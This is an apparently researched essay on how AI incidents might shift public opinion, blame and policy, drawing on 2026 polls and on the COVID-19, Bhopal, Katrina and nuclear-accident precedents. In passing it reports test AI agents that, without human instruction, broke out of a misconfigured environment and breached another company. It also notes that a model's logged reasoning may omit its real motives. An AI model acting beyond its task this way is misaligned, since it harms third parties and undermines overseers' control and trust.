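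This is close to a natural experiment, which compares people before and after an event that researchers did not arrange. It is a weak one because almost everyone heard the news, which leaves no comparison group. Opinion could also have changed for other reasons in those months, when AI company leaders called for a slowdown and data centers became an issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Those elections ended in what NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) calls a sweeping Democratic victory. Still, if the two events had changed opinion a lot, the change should show up where the same pollster repeated the same question.

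Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of respondents who saw AI having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. Even if opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by three points or more about one time in six. Both polls came after the breach, so comparing them can't measure its effect, only that of Coxon's resignation and the other news of those weeks.

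Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after both incidents. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. Both polls had similar margins of error, so a true rise of more than about three points is unlikely. The large shift came before either incident. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was up 11 points from April 2025.

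Other comparisons are less reliable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share fell from 75% to 65%. This drop is more likely to reflect how the two pollsters handled "not sure" than a decline in public concern.

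Polls on the fear of losing control are also hard to compare. The 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026 is a share of voters, while in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% of all adults said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The wording may differ too. The two figures don't suggest that the breach made this fear more common, but they can't show that it fell either.

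YouGov reported in a September headline that concerns were "rising quickly", so not every pollster found opinion flat. A flat average may also hide movement in opposite directions. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Donald Trump had meanwhile dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, and some Republicans may have followed him while Democrats moved the other way. This is only a guess, because the figures come from two different pollsters, but a real disaster could plausibly divide a country in this way while barely changing the national figure.

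In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so it is hard to attribute the weak reaction to people missing the news, although they may have followed that story without knowing what the agents did. Many people may have thought of the breach as another hack. Two months later, 52% told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. The best estimate is therefore that events without deaths move average opinion by a few points at most, while politicians can react much more strongly.

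### What a disaster could still change

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A disaster could raise that support by at most 14 points, which survey researchers call a ceiling effect. Trust in the companies also has little room to fall, as 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity's future in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

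People's opinions have more room to grow stronger. Of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, about half were only "somewhat" concerned. In the ABC poll, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society, less than a third of all who called it bad. The people who want to slow AI down matter most for policy. If a third of those who chose "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll switched to "stop", support for a halt would rise from 30% to about 46%, while the share wanting at least a slowdown would stay at 77%.

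Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured a small shift of this kind at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who also raised counterarguments, and took questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed identical surveys before and after. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96%. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

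After the talk, the audience also gave a higher probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average rise was 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject and 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

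These numbers can't be applied to the general public, because the audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title and started out far more worried than most people. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement about a global priority. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, and there was no comparison group. People answered straight after the talk, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted a week. The survey asked about priorities and probabilities, not support for any particular law. The pattern among newcomers is still useful, because most of the public would be newcomers to the details of an AI takeover attempt.

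Salience, or how highly voters rank AI among issues, has the most room to rise. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. This counts against the idea that a disaster would change public opinion mainly by convincing people that AI is dangerous, since many already believe it is and rank other issues higher.

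Concern about AI seems to grow stronger when AI affects people at home. In Change Research polls from Alberto's compilation, support for building data centers locally fell from 51% of voters in March 2025 to about 25% by April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%. No accident caused that change, which is many times larger than any in the polls around the breach and the resignation. In a Gallup poll that May, 48% were strongly opposed to an AI data center in their area, and opponents mostly cited water, energy, quality of life and costs. People can also act on their opposition to a data center, for example by going to a council meeting. Turnout at these meetings and sign-ups to protest groups show willingness to act better than poll answers do. Scenario A would give millions of people a grievance at home all at once, which the July breach did not.

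## Who gets blamed when the cause is disputed

After a week without power, millions of people would be angry, and their demands would depend on whom they blamed. They could disagree about whether an AI system caused the harm or made it worse, and about who should have prevented it. Everyone might accept that AI agents caused the blackout in scenario A and still argue for years over whether the developer, the grid operator or the government was at fault.

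### Six culprits

| Who people blame | Their reasoning | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It built a system it couldn't control | Liability, licences, outside safety tests |
| The operator | It let software run something vital without a backup | Limits on where AI may be used, manual overrides |
| A malicious user | A criminal or terrorist misused a tool | Policing, identity checks, restricted access |
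| A foreign state | A hostile government attacked | Sanctions, retaliation, more AI for defence |
| The regulator | Officials ignored the warnings | Resignations, an inquiry, a stronger agency |
| The technology itself | Nobody can make such systems safe | A moratorium or a ban |

Only the last verdict leads directly to halting AI development. People who blame one developer may want it punished but be content to let its rivals continue. Blaming a foreign state could even speed up AI development. If a rival government used AI to attack the grid, it would probably do so during a wider crisis, when voters would have little attention left for the companies that make the software. A person can hold several verdicts at once, but a politician who has to choose a single bill will usually target one culprit.

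### COVID-19 and the question that stayed open

There are two main accounts of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In one, the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps at a market in the Chinese city of Wuhan. In the other, it reached people through a research accident. The second account doesn't require anyone to have engineered the virus, since a researcher could have caught a natural one while collecting samples from bats.

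Al Jazeera (2026) summarises the scientific evidence. A paper in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020 concluded from the genome that the virus was not a laboratory construct. Later studies in *Science* identified two early lineages, linked them to at least two separate jumps from animals, and placed the market at the centre of the early outbreak. The World Health Organization agreed that the market helped spread the virus but could not establish that the first human infection happened there. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related viruses, and American intelligence officials thought some of its staff may have taken too few precautions, but the officials found no direct evidence that the institute had held this virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic.

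American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of Covid-19 since 2021. That year four of them favoured a natural origin with low confidence, one favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence and three could not decide, according to WISH-TV's *Energy Department*. "Low confidence" means that an agency leans one way on weak information. The Energy Department joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory accident in 2023, and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory theory, quotes a memo from that month in which four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still considered an animal the most likely source. These leanings are not scientific findings, as Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions* stresses in its title.

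Politicians have been much more certain. The CIA's review began under President Biden and ended before President Trump took office, according to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*. But the public heard about it under Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2023 he had called a leak "the only theory supported by science, intelligence, and common sense". People could therefore see the same judgement as the work of analysts serving a Democratic president or as the opinion of a Trump appointee. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) then presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19.

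Polls over the same years found growing belief that the virus came from a laboratory. In March 2020, Pew found that 29% of Americans thought someone had made it in one (37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats). In a mid-2021 poll by Politico and Harvard, 52% thought it had leaked from one (59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats). By March 2023, YouGov put the figure at 66% (85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats). The gap between the parties was 16 points, then 7, then 32. Some of the early rise is artificial, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and a virus can leak from a laboratory that didn't make it.

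Party cues, the hints people take from politicians they trust, could account for much of the gap. Trump promoted the laboratory theory in 2020, and many Democrats saw it as an excuse for his handling of the pandemic. In May 2021, Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look into the theory, which made it respectable for Democrats, and the gap that summer was small. It was wide again by 2023, when Republicans in the House of Representatives were investigating the theory. Nobody ran an experiment on this, and party cues can't explain everything, because belief rose a lot in both parties. Chinese secrecy and the presence of a virus laboratory in the same city probably persuaded many people too. A decisive finding would have reduced the influence of party loyalty, but none came. According to a 2023 memo quoted by Hart, evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would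 count heavily in favor of the laboratory theory. The memo also lists what was still unknown, with "No specific action planned" recorded for the first two items.

Agreement about the cause did not bring agreement on policy either. By 2023 most people in both parties suspected a leak, but a leak can justify punishing China, tightening laboratory safety or ending research that makes viruses more dangerous. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Republican senator Tom Cotton called for holding China accountable after the CIA's announcement. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, Trump ended federal funding for the riskiest virus research in China and some other countries and paused it at home until officials wrote new rules. He did this by executive order, so he did not need Democratic votes. Some policies don't seem to require agreement about the cause. Stockpiles of protective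 equipment and monitoring of wastewater would help against a pandemic from either source, but governments did surprisingly little about them.

### Union Carbide's saboteur

At Bhopal, people disputed how the leak happened but not where the gas came from. In December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in the Indian city. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the gas immediately killed at least 3,800 people. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a runaway reaction. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company.

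As the lawsuits advanced, Union Carbide grew more certain that sabotage had caused the Bhopal disaster. In March 1985 its chairman, Warren Anderson, would not speculate about sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. By the end of that year, when an American judge was about to hear whether the claims belonged in the United States or India, Anderson was telling employees that a deliberate act was the only plausible explanation. Executives said the reaction needed 120 to 240 gallons of water, and that so much could get into a sealed tank only if someone put it there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. India's chief scientist, Srinivas Varadarajan, replied that a little water and a trace of iron would be enough, and that workers had been washing pipes nearby.

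The company may have been right that water entered the tank but wrong that a saboteur put it there. Frontline's *Justice denied* (2010), which reports an Indian criminal court's verdict 25 years after the disaster, puts the amount at about 500 litres (130 gallons) but says it came in through the plant's own pipes. Broughton says that numerous independent sources discredited the sabotage theory. Even if it were true, sabotage would explain only how the water got in. The refrigeration meant to cool the tank was off, the tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of action, and the device for neutralising the gas was not working. The court convicted seven Indian managers and staff of negligence.

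After the Bhopal disaster, each side's explanation of the cause suited its legal position. Union Carbide blamed a worker and pointed out that its subsidiary ran the plant, while most of the subsidiary's managers blamed the design. The plant's research director told the Los Angeles Times that India needed the design to be defective and the company needed it to be perfect. Union Carbide was still blaming sabotage in 2009, according to Deccan Herald's *Union Carbide says executives not to blame for Bhopal*.

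The claim worsened the company's already terrible reputation in India. An AI company that blamed a hacker for a disaster could expect the same if reporters then found that it had switched off its safeguards to save money.

### Party labels after Hurricane Katrina

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the cause was obvious, but local, state and federal officials had all failed in some way. START's *Assigning Blame* (2006) describes a May 2006 survey in which Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked 397 American adults to rank seven officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and damage. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles and some saw both. Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party, while job titles helped them match blame more closely to the officials' duties.

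The result about job titles is encouraging, and Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, similarly found that when Republicans and Democrats learned the officials' jobs, both groups shifted blame in the same direction. Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014), in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, got a less encouraging result in an experiment on blame for the September 11 attacks. They chose appointees whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so they could truthfully link the same person to either party. Party bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks. Perhaps a job title helps people identify the relevant official, and party then affects how harshly they judge that official.

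The bias can last for years. Years after Hurricane Katrina, Public Policy Polling asked Louisiana Republicans who was more to blame for the poor federal response. ThinkProgress reported that 29% said Barack Obama, who was a new senator when the hurricane hit, 28% said George W. Bush, and 44% were unsure. Some of the 29% were probably just expressing their dislike of Obama.

### What investigators could prove about AI

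AI systems leave better evidence than viruses do. A developer's logs can record what a user asked, what the model wrote, which commands it sent and when. The victim's network keeps its own records, so an investigator can check one against the other. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which code changed was a clear sign that they were using AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model for most of a hacking operation. In some cases, though, AI's role remains unclear. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, commentators cited the attack as a sign of what was coming, although investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved.

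The break-in at Hugging Face that same month is the best test so far. METR's investigators could establish how many agents took part and how they communicated, but were more careful about motive. Logs are good evidence of what a model did but weaker evidence of why, because its written reasoning may leave out whatever drove its choice.

OpenAI's failure to seal the test environment was a human mistake, and a spokesman could fairly call the test misconfigured, but no human told the agents to attack another company. Either a sealed environment or agents that kept to their task would have prevented the breach, so both failures were causes. Likewise, the water and the broken refrigeration both contributed to the Bhopal disaster. A company will prefer the cause it can fix quickly, while its critics will prefer the one that applies to every similar model. Blaming the test environment suggests a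 need for stricter rules on testing, and blaming the agents suggests not building such agents until someone can control them. An investigation that reports only one cause therefore favors one of these policies.

Outside investigators depend heavily on the developer, which usually owns or rents the computers the model runs on and so holds the logs, the training records and the settings of any failed safeguard. The developer has legitimate reasons to guard these files, such as customers' privacy, and self-interested ones, since they would help anyone suing it. Broughton complained that twenty years after the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide had still not stated exactly what was in the gas cloud. A law requiring companies to preserve their logs and give them to an independent body would do more to settle the cause of an AI disaster than public statements would.

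The cause in Scenario A would be fairly easy to establish even if the developer were slow to help. Grid operators would have their own records, from many places at once, of the commands that cut the power. Stopping the agents would also be a rough test of the cause, since few people would believe in a coincidence if the attacks ended everywhere at that moment.

Scenario B lacks all of this. A pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Its maker could have spread the questions across several accounts and models, or used a model on a private computer, in which case no company would have a record. If a company's filters had missed a dangerous conversation, the company might not have kept it.

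Even if investigators find the conversation, it might not show whether AI made the difference. Suppose that a person with a certain level of skill has a 2% chance of making the pathogen without AI and a 5% chance with it, and that AI never hinders anyone who would have succeeded alone. Then three of every five people who succeed with AI's help would have failed without it. The probability that AI made the difference in any one case is therefore 60%, and no log can raise it to certainty. The developer could truthfully say that the culprit might have succeeded alone, even though, as its opponents could point out, he probably wouldn't have.

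### Whether blame would split by party

One reason to expect a partisan split over blame is that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. If he or a like-minded successor were in office during a disaster, his supporters would have a cue to doubt that AI caused it, or to blame a foreign enemy. His opponents could easily blame the president for ignoring the warnings. The Katrina and September 11 experiments suggest that many people would follow such cues, and opinion on data centers in Wisconsin shows that one party's views can change quickly while the other's stay the same.

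However, AI companies have critics in both parties. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, has called for a moratorium on new data centers, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic one, proposed a bill that year requiring developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing. Similarly large majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. Companies also don't run for office under a party label, though a chief executive can become associated with a party by appearing beside a president.

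People would most likely divide over the government sooner than over the industry. In scenario A, most Republicans and Democrats would probably accept within weeks that AI agents caused the blackout, and both could be furious with the developer while disagreeing about the president. There might also be broad support for an investigation, as there was after Katrina, when Gallup found that 70% of Americans wanted an independent one. In scenario B, Republicans and Democrats would probably divide over the cause itself, as they did over COVID-19, and the split could harden long before investigators had any findings.

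## How nuclear accidents changed opinion, protest and policy

Nobody seriously disputed that reactors were at the centre of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In that respect, the accidents resemble scenario A more than scenario B. Pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years, so there are figures from before and after each accident. Because the news reached many countries at once, researchers can study why some turned against reactors while their neighbours kept building them.

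### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a series of failures cut off the cooling water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the top half of its core collapsed and melted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. About 140,000 people left the area, although nobody died and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

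Officials contradicted one another from the start. A vice president of Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, said the accident was not serious, and a spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, then said a meltdown was possible. Many residents who left said the conflicting information was one reason.

Rosa and Dunlap (1994) found in three decades of American polls that support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, while opposition rose from about 30% to 45% and the share of people with no opinion shrank. Some of the shift was temporary. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, tracks one question that the pollster Harris asked repeatedly. Supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents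 by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. By August their lead was back to 19 points. It vanished again around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, so the report apparently moved opinion almost as far as the accident had. By January 1980 the lead was 12 points.

Other opinions hardly changed. In October 1978, five months before the accident, 56% of Americans already opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% would have accepted one. A poll shortly after the accident found almost the same result. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. Opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety the question included, far more than the 15-point rise after the accident. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium until the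 safety questions were answered, but only 15 to 20% wanted to shut every plant for good. Quinnipiac's 2026 question about stopping AI development until companies can show it is safe has a similar form, so its results need the same caution.

A film and heavy news coverage could also have made the reaction stronger. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a reactor nearly melts down and its owner covers up the danger, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. The accident also took up about 40% of the evening television news in its first week. These influences are hard to separate from the contradictory statements because all of them reached the public within the same few weeks, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

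Heavy news coverage was probably essential to the backlash after Three Mile Island, since few people had noticed when an American fast-breeder reactor partly melted down in the 1960s. Contradictory statements about the accident clearly damaged trust, as poll after poll found that majorities believed Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on public attitudes and policy, reports that trust in the industry fell to an all-time low. The evidence that the film *The China Syndrome* affected opinion is weaker. Reporters constantly compared the accident to it, and the NRC's report called its influence "immeasurable", but measuring that influence would require comparing people who saw the film with similar people who didn't.

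Protests grew quickly. At least 65,000 people marched in Washington in May 1979, and nearly 200,000 attended a rally in New York in September. The sociologist Edward Walsh found a strong rise in anti-nuclear activity around the plant, but noted that local groups had existed before the accident.

American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the end of reactor building in the United States. Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* in 2001 that no orders had followed. Orders had collapsed after 1974, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities expected and construction costs rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between then and 1978. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, attribute the halt mainly to activists, concerned citizens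 and the mass media. Public opposition may well have contributed before 1979, since most people already rejected a plant near home. The accident came five years into the slump, so it can only have prolonged it. It probably did, because the NRC issued no operating licences for almost a year and then imposed stricter rules, which made unfinished plants more expensive.

The accident had a more direct effect on politics in Sweden. Within about a week, the Social Democrats, who had opposed a referendum on nuclear power, agreed to hold one. In March 1980 Swedes chose among three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. About 58% voted for one of the two that allowed the country to finish and use twelve reactors first, and 39% voted to close all reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. But Sweden went from six running reactors at the time of the vote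 to twelve by 1985, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986 did far more harm. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) reported 31 early deaths and 116,000 evacuees, and projected up to 28,000 additional cancer deaths worldwide over fifty years, about half of them in the Soviet Union. If very small doses of radiation do no harm, the number of additional deaths could be close to zero. Even 28,000 would be impossible to detect among ordinary cancer deaths.

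Soviet authorities admitted the Chornobyl accident only after the Western press reported it, and went ahead with the May Day parades a few days later. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ukraine* describes how this concealment damaged trust and rallies against "future Chornobyls" grew into Rukh, the movement that pressed for Ukrainian independence.

Western governments also contradicted one another. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, children were not allowed to play on the grass and lettuce was left unharvested. Across the river, around Strasbourg, French officials declared similar lettuce harmless. On Lake Constance, German farmers kept their cows indoors while Swiss cows grazed on grass contaminated by fresh fallout, and radioactive iodine in milk peaked about ten times higher on the Swiss side. In France, 63% of people thought their government was not telling the truth.

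Hohenemser and Renn compared opposition to nuclear power in eleven countries shortly before the Chernobyl accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose in every country, from 43% to 49% in the United States, by 12 points in France and by about 30 points in Finland and Greece. In Yugoslavia, it rose from 42% to 78% within three months. A year after the accident, opposition had fallen from its peak in every country but was still above its pre-accident level, and on average almost half the increase remained.

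The size of the increase and how much of it lasted seem to have depended partly on how many people had been undecided. Studies of Three Mile Island had found that undecided people who turned against nuclear power tended to stay against it, while supporters who wavered sometimes returned to supporting it. Hohenemser and Renn found that the eleven countries fit this pattern. The first jump was largest in places like Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30% of people had been undecided, and the later recovery was largest where almost everyone already had an opinion. About half of the Americans in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll gave no view on whether AI's impact on society was good or bad. If they behaved like the undecided Greeks and Yugoslavs, a disaster could leave many of them permanently opposed to AI.

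Protest did not always rise with opposition in the polls. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact*, counted anti-nuclear protests between 1975 and 1989 in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using one national newspaper in each country. When organizers and police disagreed about the size of a crowd, the study used the highest estimate to keep the bias consistent. After Chernobyl, only West Germany had a large surge in protest, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests but hardly more protesters, and Dutch rallies drew only a few dozen people, even though opposition had risen in polls in both countries.

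Policy did not closely follow either pattern. West Germany's government continued with nuclear power despite the protests, and the reactor at Brokdorf, a target of mass demonstrations, started up that October. Plans for a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria lasted until 1989, when the electricity companies dropped them because sending the fuel to France was cheaper. Italy, which had much less nuclear power, changed its policy much more. In November 1987, Italians voted by large majorities, up to about 80%, to repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry. None of the three questions was about closing the existing reactors, but the government treated the result as a vote against nuclear power and had closed all of them by 1990.

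### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan. They also knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. Radiation killed nobody at the time, but the Japanese government has since accepted that it caused one worker's death from lung cancer. The hardships of evacuating some 150,000 people, and the disruption that followed, killed more than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, many of them elderly.

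The government's chief spokesman repeatedly said that the radiation posed no immediate risk to health. Tepco, the plant's owner, took two months to acknowledge the meltdowns, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". Officials also held back computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread, and some families fled into its path.

Pollsters measured the reaction to Fukushima in more countries than ever before. Within a month of the accident, Gallup International and its partner network WIN interviewed more than 34,000 people in 47 countries, asking for their current views and what they had thought before the accident. Memory of past opinions is unreliable, so the changes are approximate. Later that year, GlobeScan polled 23,231 people in 23 countries for the BBC. It could compare some countries with a 2005 survey, but some of the change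 over those six years may have had other causes.

| Accident | Where | Opposed before | Opposed after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | United States | About 30% | About 45% | Repeated national polls |
| Chernobyl | United States | 43% | 49% | National polls, sample sizes not given |
| Chernobyl | Yugoslavia | 42% | 78% | The same |
| Fukushima | 47 countries | 32% | 43% | WIN/Gallup International, earlier view from memory |
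| Fukushima | Japan | 28% | 47% | The same |
| Fukushima | Japan | 76% | 84% | GlobeScan, 2005 and 2011 |
| Fukushima | Germany | 73% | 90% | The same |
| Fukushima | France | 66% | 83% | The same |

The two sets of Japanese figures can both be right because they measure different things. GlobeScan counted people as opponents of new reactors if they wanted to keep the existing ones and build no more. Many of those people could tell another pollster that they were in favour of nuclear power.

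Germans protested sooner after the Fukushima accident than the Japanese, and in greater numbers. On March 26, 2011, two weeks after the accident, demonstrators marched in Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne and Munich. Organizers claimed 250,000 in all, including 120,000 in Berlin, where police estimated just over 100,000. Japan's largest demonstration was in Tokyo in July 2012, sixteen months after the accident, after the government had decided to restart two reactors. Organizers claimed 170,000 people, but police estimated 75,000. By the organizers' figures, about 3,000 of every million Germans marched, compared with 1,300 of every million Japanese, although the accident happened some 9,000 kilometres from Germany.

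Germany's government also changed course faster than any other. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the working lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years. Three days after the earthquake she suspended the extension, and in June 2011 parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. But an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power on roughly that timetable. After the accident, Merkel's government was therefore reversing a recent and unpopular exception to an old policy, which is easier than creating a new one.

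In Italy, which had no working reactors, about 94% of voters in a June 2011 referendum rejected the government's plan to build some. France ordered safety checks and kept its 58 reactors running, although GlobeScan found the same 17-point rise in opposition there as in Germany. A later French government promised to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity from about three quarters to half, but its successors postponed that target and then abandoned it.

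### Why the same accident had different effects

After Chernobyl, Hohenemser and Renn found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's average radiation dose and the rise in opposition to nuclear power there, and the correlation was still 0.79 a year later. Perhaps people were simply reacting to the danger they were in. Nobody can see or feel radiation at these levels, so they must have learned about it from the news and from official precautions such as bans on milk. The precautions themselves may have frightened people. Opposition also rose more in countries whose authorities did more to reduce exposure, but the data can't show whether the precautions raised the opposition, the opposition led to the precautions, or high radiation caused both.

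Koopmans and Duyvendak reject radiation as an explanation for protest. They argue that no government or citizen could tell in the first weeks which country was worst affected, because there were hot spots all over Europe and the weather changed daily. Yet ranking the four countries by the average doses that Hohenemser and Renn reported gives almost the same order as ranking them by protest.

| Country | Average dose over 50 years (millisieverts) | Movement in April 1986 | Protest after Chernobyl |
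|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.95 | Large campaign under way at Wackersdorf | Surge |
| Switzerland | 0.72 | Local conflict over a plant at Kaiseraugst | A few mass demonstrations |
| Netherlands | 0.23 | Largely inactive since 1981 | No change |
| France | 0.22 | Marginal since 1981 | Slightly more events, hardly more people |

With only these four cases, radiation and existing movements explain the protests about equally well. Other evidence points to the movements. In West Germany, huge crowds protested at Brokdorf, in the north, where little fallout had landed. Fukushima is a better test, because Germany received almost no radiation from it but still had bigger protests per head than Japan.

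After an accident, a campaign already under way gives people an organization to join and a nearby target to protest against. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 people had demonstrated against the Wackersdorf plant. In 2011, German activists had spent months fighting Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes, and the day after the earthquake in Japan, about 60,000 of them formed a long-planned human chain from Stuttgart to a nearby reactor. An existing movement can also give people information independent of the government. An interview in Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl* describes Germans going out with their own Geiger counters in 1986. Japan's movement was much weaker in March 2011, which may be why its protests took over a year to peak.

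Governments can also weaken protest by postponing the project that people oppose. The Dutch government was about to choose a site for two new reactors when Chernobyl happened, shortly before a national election. It quickly postponed the decision, and opponents lost their best reason to march. The Swiss government did the same with the planned Kaiseraugst reactor in October 1986. Both governments gave up little at the time, but neither country ever built the reactors.

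Another explanation is how easily opponents can influence the state. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which covers the period before Chernobyl, compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It classes a political system as open or closed by how easily outsiders can get their demands into it, and a state as strong or weak by how well it can carry out its decisions. Sweden was open and strong, the United States open and weak, France closed and strong, and West Germany closed and weak. Open systems encourage people to lobby, petition and vote, while closed ones push them towards confrontation. A strong state can make real changes to policy if persuaded, or ignore its opponents if not. In a weak state, opponents can often block a programme without persuading the government to abandon it.

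By 1986 no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence, but lawsuits could still cause long and expensive delays. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* similarly credits official channels of influence with helping opponents in West Germany, Switzerland and Sweden delay the expansion of nuclear power. Kitschelt considered a rival theory, that governments protect nuclear power most when their other energy companies are weak. This fits France but not West Germany or Sweden, which retreated from nuclear power even though their energy industries were also weak.

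Institutions alone can't explain changes over time, however. In the late 1970s France had the most active anti-nuclear movement in Europe, and by 1986 it had almost none, although the French state was as closed and strong as before. But the movement had lost the support of the Socialists, who backed it in opposition, then won office in 1981 and continued the nuclear programme almost unaltered. West Germany's Social Democrats, by contrast, turned against nuclear power, opposing the Wackersdorf plant from 1984 and calling for a ten-year phase-out after Chernobyl. Several state governments also issued stricter health warnings than the federal government, so the public had no single official account to believe.

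Most of these studies rely on the same few countries. Kolb tried to fix this in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* by comparing 18 countries before Chernobyl. He found that institutions, public opinion and conflict among elites all influenced how far governments cut their nuclear programmes. The movement's demands also mattered, since preventing a country's first reactor is easier than closing reactors that someone has already paid for. The Dutch movement, for example, blocked new plants but failed to close the two that existed.

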